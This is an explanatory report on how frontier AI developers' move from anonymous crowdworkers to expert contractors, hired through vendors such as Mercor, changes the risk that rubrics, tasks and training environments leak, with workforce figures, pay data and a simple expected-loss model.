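# From anonymous crowdworkers to credentialed experts in frontier AI data work: the effect on leak risk

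## What is frontier data work, and how can it leak?

Frontier data work is the paid human labour in the later stages of training the most capable AI models. People write tasks, grade answers and build practice exercises, and developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use the results to improve their models at law, medicine, programming and many other kinds of work. Developers used to rely mostly on crowdworkers, who earn a small fee per task through an online platform and whom the client usually knows only by an account number. Since 2023 developers have turned increasingly to expert contractors, who are self-employed professionals with checkable qualifications and who write, grade or design training material in their own field. Firms called data vendors recruit and manage the workers and sell developers the resulting data or the workers' time. Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing are among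 the best known.

The work therefore passes through the hands of people whom the developer does not employ, and a good deal of it is secret.

### What the workers make

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large amount of text. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to do what a user asks. In the next stage, post-training, human judgments and practice on graded tasks shape what the model does.

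*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic training method, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and a separate "reward model" learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI hired only about 40 contractors, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. With their data, a small InstructGPT produced answers that human judges preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

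The ranking step is an example of a preference comparison: a worker's ranking of two or more model answers to the same prompt. Given the prompt "Write a story about a wise frog", a worker might read between four and nine candidate stories and put them in order. Nine stories yield 36 pairs, each of which tells the reward model that one story beat another. The reward model gives every answer a number, r, and training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two of them matches the odds that a person would choose one over the other:

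P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A one-point gap means people would pick A about 73% of the time. The worker does not have to explain the choice or know anything about the subject.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer to a task. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 legal and financial professionals to write 1,100 realistic questions, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. Every criterion is a statement that a grader can mark true or false, with a whole-number weight between −10 and +10. An answer fails if it doesn't meet a criterion weighted 8 or more, and a negative weight penalises a mistake. One negative criterion is "The response discusses IRC Section 355", which penalises an answer for discussing a provision of the US tax code that has no bearing on the question. It takes a tax specialist to anticipate that mistake,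 but once the criterion is written, a language model can check thousands of answers for it.

This is why rubrics are useful in post-training, and also why they are worth stealing. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes lists of 7 to 20 items that served directly as the reward in training. In an experiment in *Rubricon* (2026), the same model went through the same training recipe with two different sets of machine-written rubrics, and one set produced better medical answers at every checkpoint, as measured against rubrics that experts had written. The grader seems to matter less. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, a study from Handshake and ETH Zurich, found that cheap grading models cut the cost of grading by about 99% and gave up only one to three points on average in the trained model's score. So the value appears to sit in the tasks and rubrics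 more than in the machinery that applies them, which would suit a thief. (Both 2026 experiments used models of nine billion parameters at most, far smaller than those at the frontier.)

The third product is the training environment, a simulated task with tools, files and an automatic grader, in which a model practises and earns rewards. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of an imitation Excel in which the model has to build a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data. The grader compares the result with a reference solution.

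Environments can be much bigger than that. For *APEX-Agents*, a benchmark that Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) published for Mercor, teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out whole client projects over five to ten days, sending each other emails and producing spreadsheets and slide decks. This produced 33 "worlds" averaging 166 files each. In one banking task, the model has to work out a company's price-to-earnings ratio by taking the share price from one file and the earnings from another. The experts also wrote a rubric and a finished correct answer, called a "gold output", for each task. Anyone can download APEX-Agents, but the private environments that Mercor sells have the same parts, judging by the talk its chief executive, Brendan Foody, gives in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*.

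### Who holds the contracts and the files

A developer usually orders data from a vendor, which finds and pays the workers, checks their work and delivers the data. Mercor, one such vendor, publishes more of its paperwork than most firms would, so it is a convenient example, though other vendors may work differently.

An expert who joins a Mercor project signs with Mercor.io Corporation. The expert first signs an offer letter, then a worker agreement and a confidentiality and inventions agreement, whose clauses Mercor will not change for individuals. These documents cover ownership of the work, exclusivity and competing jobs. Mercor's glossary describes the confidentiality agreement as protecting "the client's IP and data", so the expert promises the vendor to protect the developer's material. Mercor's *Terms of service* for workers, an older document, also bars them for two years from working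 for any company that Mercor has introduced them to. A developer that found its rubrics on the open web would probably have to go to its vendor first, because the expert's agreement is with the vendor.

The files sit mostly with the vendor, in the middle of the chain. Mercor's *RL Studio (RLS)*, a guide to the firm's production platform, says that each task contains a prompt, any input files, the rubric and the reviewers' comments. Each "project" corresponds to one client engagement. A worker can have access to several projects and can look back over tasks that reviewers have already approved. Most discussion of the work happens on Slack, also through an account that the vendor manages. The worker may be at home. Mercor's job listing *Contract Lawyer* offers fully remote work on a schedule the worker chooses, marking up contracts and writing the criteria for grading an AI's attempt at the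 same job.

The deal determines who owns the finished data. Foody describes three kinds of deal in the talk Sequoia Capital published. Most customers buy custom tasks. For the most important of these customers, Mercor sets up separate teams that work for nobody else, on datasets the customer owns. Other customers buy off-the-shelf data, which Mercor builds at its own expense and sells to several customers. A few hire experts by the hour and organise the work themselves, so the files presumably stay on the customer's systems.

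### Five routes out

In this report, a leak occurs when confidential training material or know-how reaches someone not entitled to it, whether through intent, carelessness or theft. The definition includes know-how because a rival can gain a lot from it without receiving any files. It excludes anything the owner chose to publish.

The most obvious way for data work to leak is deliberate disclosure. A worker might sell a batch of rubrics to a competitor, or post the project instructions online because of a grievance over pay.

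Carelessness probably accounts for many smaller leaks. People like to show what they have been working on, and a screenshot on LinkedIn is enough to leak it. Mercor's *Social Media and Internet Use Policies* forbid workers to name clients, post content from tasks or share questions that colleagues have asked in a project. Workers are still allowed to say that they wrote coding problems that models could not solve, which reveals a little.

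Retained knowledge is what a person remembers and can reuse for another client without copying any file. Suppose a lawyer spends three months learning which kinds of rubric criteria a model can satisfy without doing the work properly, then joins a rival developer's project. The lawyer will write better rubrics there from the first day. Mercor prohibits reusing work elsewhere, but it is hard to see how anyone could apply that rule to a person's judgment, and it isn't obvious which parts of that judgment are the professional's own skill and which are the client's secret.

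An impostor joins a project under a false identity or with borrowed credentials. Most impostors may only want the wages, but the vendor has still shown confidential material to someone whose real name it does not know. A researcher told Barber and Denain that making sure contractors are "actually verified" is part of the "grunt work" of running such projects. Mercor asks applicants for a government identity document and a selfie, and orders a background check before work begins.

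In the last route, an outsider breaks into the vendor, so no expert has to be disloyal or careless. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor had confirmed a security breach. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that such a vendor is part of several AI companies' data pipelines at once, so one break-in can expose the methods of competing firms.

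### A simple model of the loss

It helps to have a rough way of adding these routes up. For the people on a project,

Expected loss = N × p × s × V

where N is the number of workers, p is the chance that any one of them leaks during the project, s is the share of the project that each one sees, and V is the value of the whole. Disclosure, carelessness, retained knowledge and impostors all feed into p. The vendor needs a term of its own, since one breach can release everything it holds, however loyal the workforce:

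Vendor loss = b × h × V

Here b is the chance of a breach over the same period and h is the share of the project on the vendor's systems.

The terms for people resemble a scheme that security specialists already use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) divides the threat from employees and contractors into means, motive and opportunity. The paper applies this scheme to the theft and misuse of AI models, but motive corresponds roughly to p and opportunity to s. Means hardly matter here, because anyone who can read a rubric can copy it.

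The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of workers (N) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance that each one leaks (p) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share that each one sees (s) | 0.1% | 5% |
| Expected number of leakers (N × p) | 10 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss (N × p × s × V) | 1% of V | 2.5% of V |

The expected loss from the experts is two and a half times that from the crowd. Each expert is half as likely to leak as a crowdworker, and there are a tenth as many experts, but each one sees fifty times as much. To match the crowd's expected loss, either the chance of a leak per expert would have to fall to 0.2%, or the share each expert sees would have to fall to 2%.

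The two groups also differ in how likely they are to leak anything and in how much each leak exposes. If workers leak independently of one another, the crowd is almost certain to leak something, but each leak exposes only a thousandth of V. Under the same assumption, the experts have about a 61% chance of leaking nothing and a 39% chance of losing at least a twentieth of the project. A developer might reasonably fear the second situation more even if the average losses were equal. If the vendor holds the whole project, a 2.5% chance of a breach there adds as much expected loss as all hundred experts together.

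5% is not an absurd figure for s, since someone who saw one complete world of APEX-Agents would have seen about 3% of that benchmark. But Foody says in the Sequoia Capital talk that some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month, and one expert's share of an order that size would be tiny. Counting files can also understate what a worker could leak. Barber and Denain list keeping training priorities confidential among developers' reasons for bringing this work in-house, and a worker can reveal a priority in one sentence. It seems best to read s as a share of the value rather than of the files.

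V is even harder to estimate, but production costs, the price of exclusivity and gains in model performance give some indication. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, puts Mercor's payments to its contractors at over $1.5 million a day. Two founders of environment companies told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, so a buyer who agrees to one spends at least three quarters of the money on keeping the data from everyone else. Foody said in the Sequoia Capital talk that 1,800 tasks and about $500,000 of computing raised an openly available model's score on corporate-law tasks from 4.7% to 26.6%. He has a commercial interest in presenting a favorable example, but at the $2,000 per task he quotes for legal work, the tasks alone would have cost $3.6 million, and someone with a stolen set would pay only for the computing.

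V also falls over time. Foody was willing to discuss Mercor's early projects because they were a couple of years old and so "no longer super confidential".

The formula is crude in other ways too. It counts a loss twice when two people leak the same material, and it treats half a project as worth exactly half the whole. Still, it breaks a vague worry into quantities that evidence can help estimate. The following sections examine whether each quantity has risen or fallen as experts have replaced crowdworkers.

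## Who does the work now, and why did developers turn to experts?

The contractors who trained InstructGPT in 2022 fell between an anonymous crowd and a panel of experts. OpenAI selected about 40 of them after testing whether applicants could spot sensitive text and whether their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers, but it did not require a particular profession. Most of the job was ranking model outputs, which a careful person with good English can do well when the prompts are ordinary.

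### From forty contractors to expert networks

The chatbots that followed needed many more workers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, attributes ChatGPT's fluency to thousands of workers at firms such as Scale AI and Surge, who wrote what a helpful assistant would say and scored its best replies. By mid-2023 Meta had collected more than a million preference comparisons for its Llama 2 model. Little of this work seems to have required special training.

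GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, was among the first widely used datasets that only specialists could have written. It contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, all written by people who had doctorates or were working towards them. Other experts in the same field got about 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, where guessing would get 25%, even though they could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. GPQA is a test, but training was bound to run into the same problem, which is that intelligent outsiders with a search engine could no longer reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

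Vendors were meanwhile building networks to find people who could do this work. Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, and changed the business when AI developers kept asking for professionals to produce training data. Futurism's *Wage Slaves*, relying on TechCrunch, reports that Mercor had handled over 460,000 applicants at an early stage and that India was its largest source of labour. In June 2025 Mercor's chief executive said the firm had grown 45% a month for a year, according to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody* (2025). That compounds to about 86-fold, so Mercor must have started very small. He also said developers wanted fewer academics and more working doctors, lawyers and bankers, who could judge a model on the tasks of a real job.

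By November 2025, Mercor, Surge, Scale and Turing were all recruiting professionals, some at hundreds of dollars an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). This was a change for Scale, which had built its business on cheap labour in developing countries. Investors had by then valued Surge at $25 billion and Turing at $2.2 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives' February 2026 column *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*

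The most abrupt change came at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which employs many of its "AI tutors" directly rather than through a vendor. On the evening of Friday 12 September 2025, it emailed layoff notices to at least 500 of the roughly 1,500 people on its data annotation team, saying it no longer needed most generalist tutors. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) relayed the news from Business Insider, which reported it first. xAI had tested the tutors' skills beforehand. It cut off their access to company systems at once but kept paying them until their contracts ended or until 30 November. According to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, the email called this a "strategic pivot", and xAI announced on X that it would "immediately" make its specialist team ten times larger, hiring in fields such as medicine and finance.

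xAI was still hiring in March 2026, when it advertised for portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts to teach its Grok chatbot about distressed investing and collateralised loan obligations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). It is unclear whether the team ever grew tenfold. In June 2026 it included "hundreds of experts", according to an internal note quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

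### How many people, and at what pay

Most of the public figures concern Mercor. Advisor Perspectives reported that Mercor was paying around 30,000 people in February 2026, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story that ran in Malaysia in August, gives the same number. In November 2026 Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, wrote of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models, but it is hard to believe that so many are working. On these figures, fewer than one registered expert in a hundred is active at any time. The rest have presumably uploaded a CV and perhaps been interviewed by a chatbot, but most won't have seen any client material, so the 30,000 figure is much more relevant for estimating leaks.

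Daily payouts have climbed quickly. *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, an undated post by gadallon from around the end of 2025, gives $1.5 million a day, and Kannegieter gives a similar figure. Moneywise, citing Bloomberg, gives more than $2 million, and The New York Times reported more than $4 million in July 2026. The reported headcount hardly changed over the same months, so either the average contractor was earning much more by the summer or the 30,000 is an outdated round number. If both figures are right, $4 million split among 30,000 people is about $133 each per day. At $50 an hour, that is less than three hours' work, which suggests that this is a side job for many people.

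The vendor's accounts broadly agree. The Information obtained a financial document from Mercor in July 2026, and 茄子 (2026) summarised the story in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. June's revenue, multiplied by twelve, came to $2 billion. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which for June works out at roughly $3.7 million a day, close to the newspaper's figure. Because most of the money passes through to contractors, revenue makes the firm look larger than it is, a point Dina (2026) also raises in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. This does not seem to have deterred investors, who put in $750 million in November at a valuation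 of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025.

Other vendors disclose less. Handshake, which began as a recruiting service, said its annualised revenue rose from $550 million in January 2026 to more than $1 billion by April, according to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026).

Pay varies widely by field and platform. The highest rates in the table below come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The comparisons across platforms come from *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs computes from public listings, and from the board's front page, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026).

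| Work | Advertised or reported pay per hour | Date | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | October 2026 | PYMNTS, from Bloomberg |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | October 2026 | PYMNTS, from Bloomberg |
| Software engineers | Up to $120 | October 2026 | PYMNTS, from Bloomberg |
| Finance experts at Mercor | $150 | About late 2025 | gadallon |
| Biology PhDs with laboratory experience at Mercor | $60–80 | About late 2025 | gadallon |
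| Basketball experts at Mercor | $45–70 | About late 2025 | gadallon |
| Law, medicine and finance: lowest- and highest-paying platforms | $24 and $300 | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| All AI training work, median | $50 | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Generalist labellers on a Mercor project for Meta | $21, then $16 | Late 2025 | gadallon |

Half of all advertised rates are at or below $50, although press coverage focuses on the $400 lawyer. Even within law, medicine and finance, Surge's typical rate is more than twelve times that of Volga Partners, which pays $24, only slightly more than Mercor paid generalists. Vendors also use the word "expert" loosely. Mercor's basketball listing invited journalists and former players, but also "avid fans", whose qualifications nobody can check. A woman whom 凤凰网 calls Katya came to Mercor after AI had taken over much of her work in content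 marketing. She wrote model answers to the kinds of questions users ask chatbots, along with detailed criteria for judging them. She had a good deal of relevant skill but no licence that a regulator could revoke.

Many of her colleagues seem to be in a similar position, and a partner at a law firm is probably not typical. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals going through layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who do this work in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other work.

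Expert projects can also be large. Katya joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were working, and gadallon mentions a Mercor project that hired 455 finance experts. Fewer people could leak from projects of this size than from the Meta project in the table, which had about 5,000 labellers, but that is still roughly ten times the 40 or so needed for InstructGPT.

### Why developers changed

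Ranking answers is useful only if the judge can tell which one is better. Under the formula that links a reward model's scores to people's choices, the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that judges prefer one to the other. Suppose judges compare a correct answer with a wrong one that reads more smoothly. If specialists choose the correct answer nine times in ten, it scores 2.2 points higher. If lay judges split evenly, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing about correctness from the comparison. If 60% of lay judges prefer the smoother answer, the correct one scores 0.4 points lower, and training makes the model more persuasive but less accurate.

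According to a 凤凰网 feature, people in the industry began to worry more than a year before it was published that progress would level off, because chatbots trained on ratings were very good at sounding clever but still too unreliable to be of much use. GPQA had already shown that people do badly on hard science questions outside their own field. Hiring more lay judges doesn't help if they tend to prefer the same plausible mistake, because the extra votes only strengthen the reward model's preference for it.

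A model can learn to program by trial and error, without anyone's opinion, because a computer can check whether code compiles and prints what it should. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers set out to build one by paying professionals, billions of dollars in all, to write rubrics that spell out what good work consists of. A crowdworker can say which of two contracts reads better, but it takes a lawyer to list the clauses a contract needs to protect the client from serious harm.

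Rubrics also make high wages affordable. If two-thirds of Mercor's $2,000 price for a legal task reaches the lawyer, it pays for a little over three hours of work at $400 an hour, and the resulting rubric can score a model's attempts for as long as the model has something to learn from it. A ranking covers only a few particular answers, so a developer that relies on rankings has to keep buying new ones as the model changes, and paying a lawyer's rate for them would be much harder to justify.

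Developers were also running out of other places to find this knowledge. They had already taken most of what the open web offers, as Human Resources Director notes, and a lot of professional judgment never gets written down in public. Banks and law firms have the documents, but many of them don't want to help automate their own business and so refuse to sell. gadallon describes Mercor's answer, which is to hire people who used to work at such firms and pay for what they remember. Mercor's position is that this know-how belongs to the employee. (A developer that buys training data on that principle may find it awkward to object when its own contractors carry know-how to the next client.)

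Some crowdworkers had also begun using chatbots to do their tasks. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the best-known crowdwork platform, to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that between 33% and 46% of them had used a language model. A developer who buys such data pays for human work but trains its model on a chatbot's habits. The study covered only a few dozen workers and a task that chatbots find easy, so the exact percentages don't mean much. It also doesn't show that any developer gave up on crowds for this reason. Experts can use chatbots too, and someone paid $150 an hour has more to gain from saving time, but a specialist has a better chance of noticing when the chatbot is wrong.

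Developers had plenty of money to spend on experts, and Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve, though he has an interest in saying so. Experts also became easier to recruit. Few content marketers would have accepted $45 an hour while they could still make a living from content marketing, and several of the groups Bianet describes can no longer rely on the ordinary job market. AI caused some of these difficulties, including Katya's, so the industry has partly created its own labour supply.

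Of these reasons, the need for rubrics best fits the timing of the shift to experts. Evidence that crowdworkers were using chatbots was public in mid-2023, and evidence that lay judges could not assess hard science was public by the end of that year. But expert work grew fastest in 2025 and 2026, when developers were buying graded tasks for whole professions. A developer that wanted only better rankings could probably have got them by screening its crowd more carefully, as OpenAI did in 2022.

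### How far the shift has gone

No developer publishes a breakdown of its data workforce. The closest thing to one comes from academic research on language technology, where scientists also pay people to label text and judge models' output, and usually report who those people were. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,603 papers published in the field's main conferences and journals between 2018 and 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the details of 2,667 separate labelling tasks, after checking its output against 41 papers coded by hand.

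| Labelling tasks in published research | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers did the task | 358 (46.7%) | 476 (25.0%) |
| Another specified group did it, such as students, experts or hired assistants | 247 (32.2%) | 1,009 (53.1%) |
| The annotators had high expertise | 147 (19.2%) | 708 (37.2%) |
| The task needed no special knowledge | 448 (58.5%) | 613 (32.2%) |

Crowdsourced tasks fell as a proportion of the total but rose in number. Researchers reported a third more of them in the later period than in the earlier one, while expert tasks grew nearly fivefold. The sample contains two and a half times as many tasks from the later years. The fall in tasks that need no special knowledge also suggests that a good part of the change is in what researchers ask, not only in whom they ask.

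These categories are hard to code. Two people reading the same paper agreed on the annotators' level of expertise only 52% of the time, and on how the researchers had recruited them 66% of the time. The model did about as badly. Random mistakes would normally blur a difference between periods, not create one. Fuller reporting is a bigger worry, since it could reveal experts who had been there all along, but it can't account for much of the change. When every task with unknown recruitment is left out, the crowd's share still falls by half, from 54% to 27%.

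The larger difficulty is that academic labelling differs from the work AI companies pay for. Kunilovskaya and colleagues count trained linguists and language-technology researchers as highly expert when they mark up linguistic features, but these annotators don't earn $400 an hour for it. The audit is decent evidence that people who need human judgments have been moving towards specialists while still using crowds. It doesn't show how much of the work at OpenAI or Google goes to each group.

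Reports from the industry support this. The Mercor project with about 5,000 labellers, code-named Musen, was for Meta. In late 2025 Mercor, the best-known of the expert vendors, closed it and invited the workers to join a nearly identical project at $16 an hour. Google has used "raters" from a contractor, GlobalLogic, to check its Gemini model and the AI summaries in its search engine. *Human Resources Director*, drawing on *The Guardian*, describes one rater whose time limit for reading, fact-checking and scoring about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, describes low-paid data workers in the United States who complain of unpaid training and of waiting for work.

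Developers have added experts to a generalist workforce that is still large, and both groups may well be working on the same model. Prolific, a British platform that many researchers use, says experts now make up 30% of its participants, PYMNTS reports. In December 2026, people could still earn $70 by filming a set of short videos at home with an iPhone and a television, according to AITraining.jobs' *Record Videos at Home for AI*.

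### When the model has learned the skill

Some expert jobs don't last long. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, trained models in Portuguese and creative writing for Mercor. In June 2026 she told a Wall Street Journal podcast that her corrections became unnecessary within about a week because the model had learned from them. But the client may have switched to a newer model that already wrote good Portuguese, and a contractor would have no way to know. Katya's project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor announced a few days later that it was over. Longreads concludes that this kind of gig will last only until machines can mimic the skill, and that people will eventually run out of skills to sell.

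xAI may be a larger example. In June 2026, nine months after promising to multiply its specialists, it paused hiring them, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). But a company can stop hiring for many reasons, and xAI replaced the head of the team less than a week later. The pause doesn't show that Grok had learned enough finance.

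Demand across the industry shows little sign of falling. The job board counted 4,968 open roles on 5 December 2026. Mercor told investors in the summer that it expected annualised revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of the year, up from $2 billion in June. Vendors seem to cope by moving to narrower subjects as models master the broader ones. Recent listings have asked for a physicist who specialises in general relativity, a voice actor who can play a customer-service agent in fluent Hebrew, and a doctor who knows the Rwandan primary care system. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone, each with tasks on which nobody has yet tested a model. Mercor does expect its customers to change, and according to 茄子, it hopes to get less than a third of its revenue from foundation-model developers by 2030, with the rest coming from smaller AI companies and ordinary large businesses.

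Rapid turnover raises the number of people who could leak. A vendor that pays 30,000 contractors in February and 30,000 in July may have shown client material to many more than 30,000 people over that period, and those who left still remember some of it. Turnover also affects the value of a leak. Once a developer's model has mastered a task, the developer has little further use for the task's rubric, but the rubric could be as useful as ever to a rival whose model still fails the task.

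## What does an expert see that a crowdworker did not?

The damage from a leak depends on how much the leaker has learned about both the material itself and the task context, which is the purpose, client, model and grading of the work beyond the single item in front of them. Crowdworkers who ranked chatbot answers usually learned little about the task context. An expert who writes rubrics has to know a good deal about what the developer wants, because the job is to write it down.

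### A ranking and a rubric

Suppose a crowdworker ranks nine answers to a prompt and leaks the ranking, which reads "4, 9, 1, 7, 2, 8, 3, 6, 5". Nine answers can be ordered in 9! = 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries at most log2(362,880), or about 18.5 bits of information. The ranking is useless without the answers, and someone who had them would still have to guess why the crowdworker put the fourth one first.

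Even the complete set of rankings used to train InstructGPT's reward model was small. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts, and if contractors had ranked nine answers for each, the most they ever ranked, the rankings would have come to about 76 kilobytes. A rival could also have bought similar rankings. OpenAI hired a second group of contractors from the same vendors without giving them its screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT's answers about as often as the first did. Someone who stole the prompts and answers along with the rankings could have trained a reward model, but each of the roughly 40 contractors had only a fraction of the prompts and answers.

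A rubric is different because it makes sense on its own. One example is HealthBench, a public test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional, with 48,562 different criteria in total, or about ten per conversation. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested DR. INFO, a medical assistant from their own company, Synduct. They illustrate the scoring with a conversation in which the user has a patient with haemophilia who is bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure keeps dropping despite treatment. They list four criteria, paraphrased here.

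| Criterion | Points | Did DR. INFO's answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No |
| Fails to tell the user to call for emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions giving fluids to restore blood pressure | +7 | Yes |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | No |

The score is the points earned minus the points lost, divided by the total positive points available, and negative scores count as zero. DR. INFO earned 7 points and lost 10, which makes −3 out of 25, so it scored zero on these criteria. If the same answer had opened with "Call the rapid response team", it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68.

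Anyone who reads the rubric can see that this one sentence matters more than all the advice about treatment. The first criterion, about 150 characters long, begins "Instructs the user to call for help" and lists whom to call in different settings. At roughly one bit per character, the usual estimate for English, it carries about eight times as much information as the ranking. More importantly, a reader can apply it to strokes and overdoses without seeing the conversation it came from.

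OpenAI published HealthBench, but other people's uses of it show what a thief could do with a private rubric. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 HealthBench criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, without changing the grading prompt or settings. Rubrics that doctors wrote for OpenAI can therefore grade a competitor's product. Synduct uses HealthBench to look for weaknesses in its own product, DR. INFO, and reports a score of 0.68 on the test's hardest thousand conversations, where OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.46. That doesn't show that the rubrics improved DR. INFO, which also looks up medical literature before answering, but they did let a small company compare its product with OpenAI's without recruiting 262 physicians of its own.

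Some earlier contractors also learned about the lab they worked for. OpenAI gave the InstructGPT contractors detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It also told them to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so anyone who did both jobs learned something about OpenAI's priorities. But these contractors had been selected for a close-knit project, and a worker picking up small tasks from a large platform would normally have learned less.

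### Whole tasks with the answers attached

A rubric usually comes with the task it grades, and these tasks have become larger. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. A professional would need about seven hours for a typical task.

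GDPval also shows how much preference comparisons have changed. Experts ranked unlabelled work by models and people, much as the InstructGPT contractors ranked answers. But each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the experts had to write detailed justifications. OpenAI sorted the justifications by theme and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. A ranking with reasons reveals far more than one without, and a few dozen might be enough to show a developer what to fix first.

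Mercor's APEX goes further, because its rubrics often contain the answers. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 secret tasks in banking, consulting, law and medicine, and another 100 that Mercor has published. In one published task, a private-equity firm is considering buying a distributor of heating and air-conditioning supplies. The model has to calculate what investors would earn if the firm sold the business in either of two years. The first criterion gives the annual return for a sale in the earlier year as 29.79%, and the grader accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09%.

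If a criterion like that leaks from the secret part of the test, a model trained on the answers could score well without being able to do the work. The test would then no longer measure what Mercor built it to measure, even if no rival learned anything useful from the leak. This could happen by accident if someone posted a few tasks online and a developer later collected them with other web data for training.

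Developers don't publish their private training sets, but they appear to make them in much the same way. 凤凰网's feature describes private projects at Mercor that closely resemble APEX-Agents. One example is an imaginary mining company deciding whether to enter the data-centre business. Once a team has produced the company's files, a second team uses them to write tasks that defeat the model. Storyboard18 reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to describe tasks from their past jobs and upload the actual files they had produced, after removing confidential details with a special tool. Those are the same two ingredients as in GDPval. (They also create an opportunity for leaks in the other direction, from the contractors' former employers to OpenAI.)

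The published projects give a rough idea of how much one person handles. The averages below assume that everyone did an equal share and saw nobody else's work.

| Project | People | Items per person | What an item contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT rankings | About 40 | 825 prompts | Four to nine answers and their order |
| HealthBench | 262 | 19 conversations | About ten criteria with points |
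| APEX, secret part | 137 | 3 tasks | Source documents and about 15 criteria |
| APEX-Agents | 256 | 2 tasks | A world of 166 files, about four criteria and a finished answer |

By this count, an InstructGPT contractor saw 2.5% of the project and a HealthBench physician 0.4%. Both figures are well below the 5% in the invented example that introduced the formula for expected loss. Review raises these shares because reviewers see the files too, and each GDPval task went through an average of five human reviews. If HealthBench had used as many, each by a different physician, each physician would have seen about 2.3% of the project. Experts therefore don't necessarily see a larger share of the files than InstructGPT's contractors did, and the bigger change is in how much each file reveals.

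### What building an environment teaches

Someone who builds training environments learns which skills the developer is paying for, sometimes just from the name of their team. One group of workers belonged to "Management Consulting World No. 133". If Mercor numbers its worlds in order, it had commissioned at least 133 in that field, compared with 11 in APEX-Agents. A competitor would probably like to know that somebody is spending so much on consulting environments.

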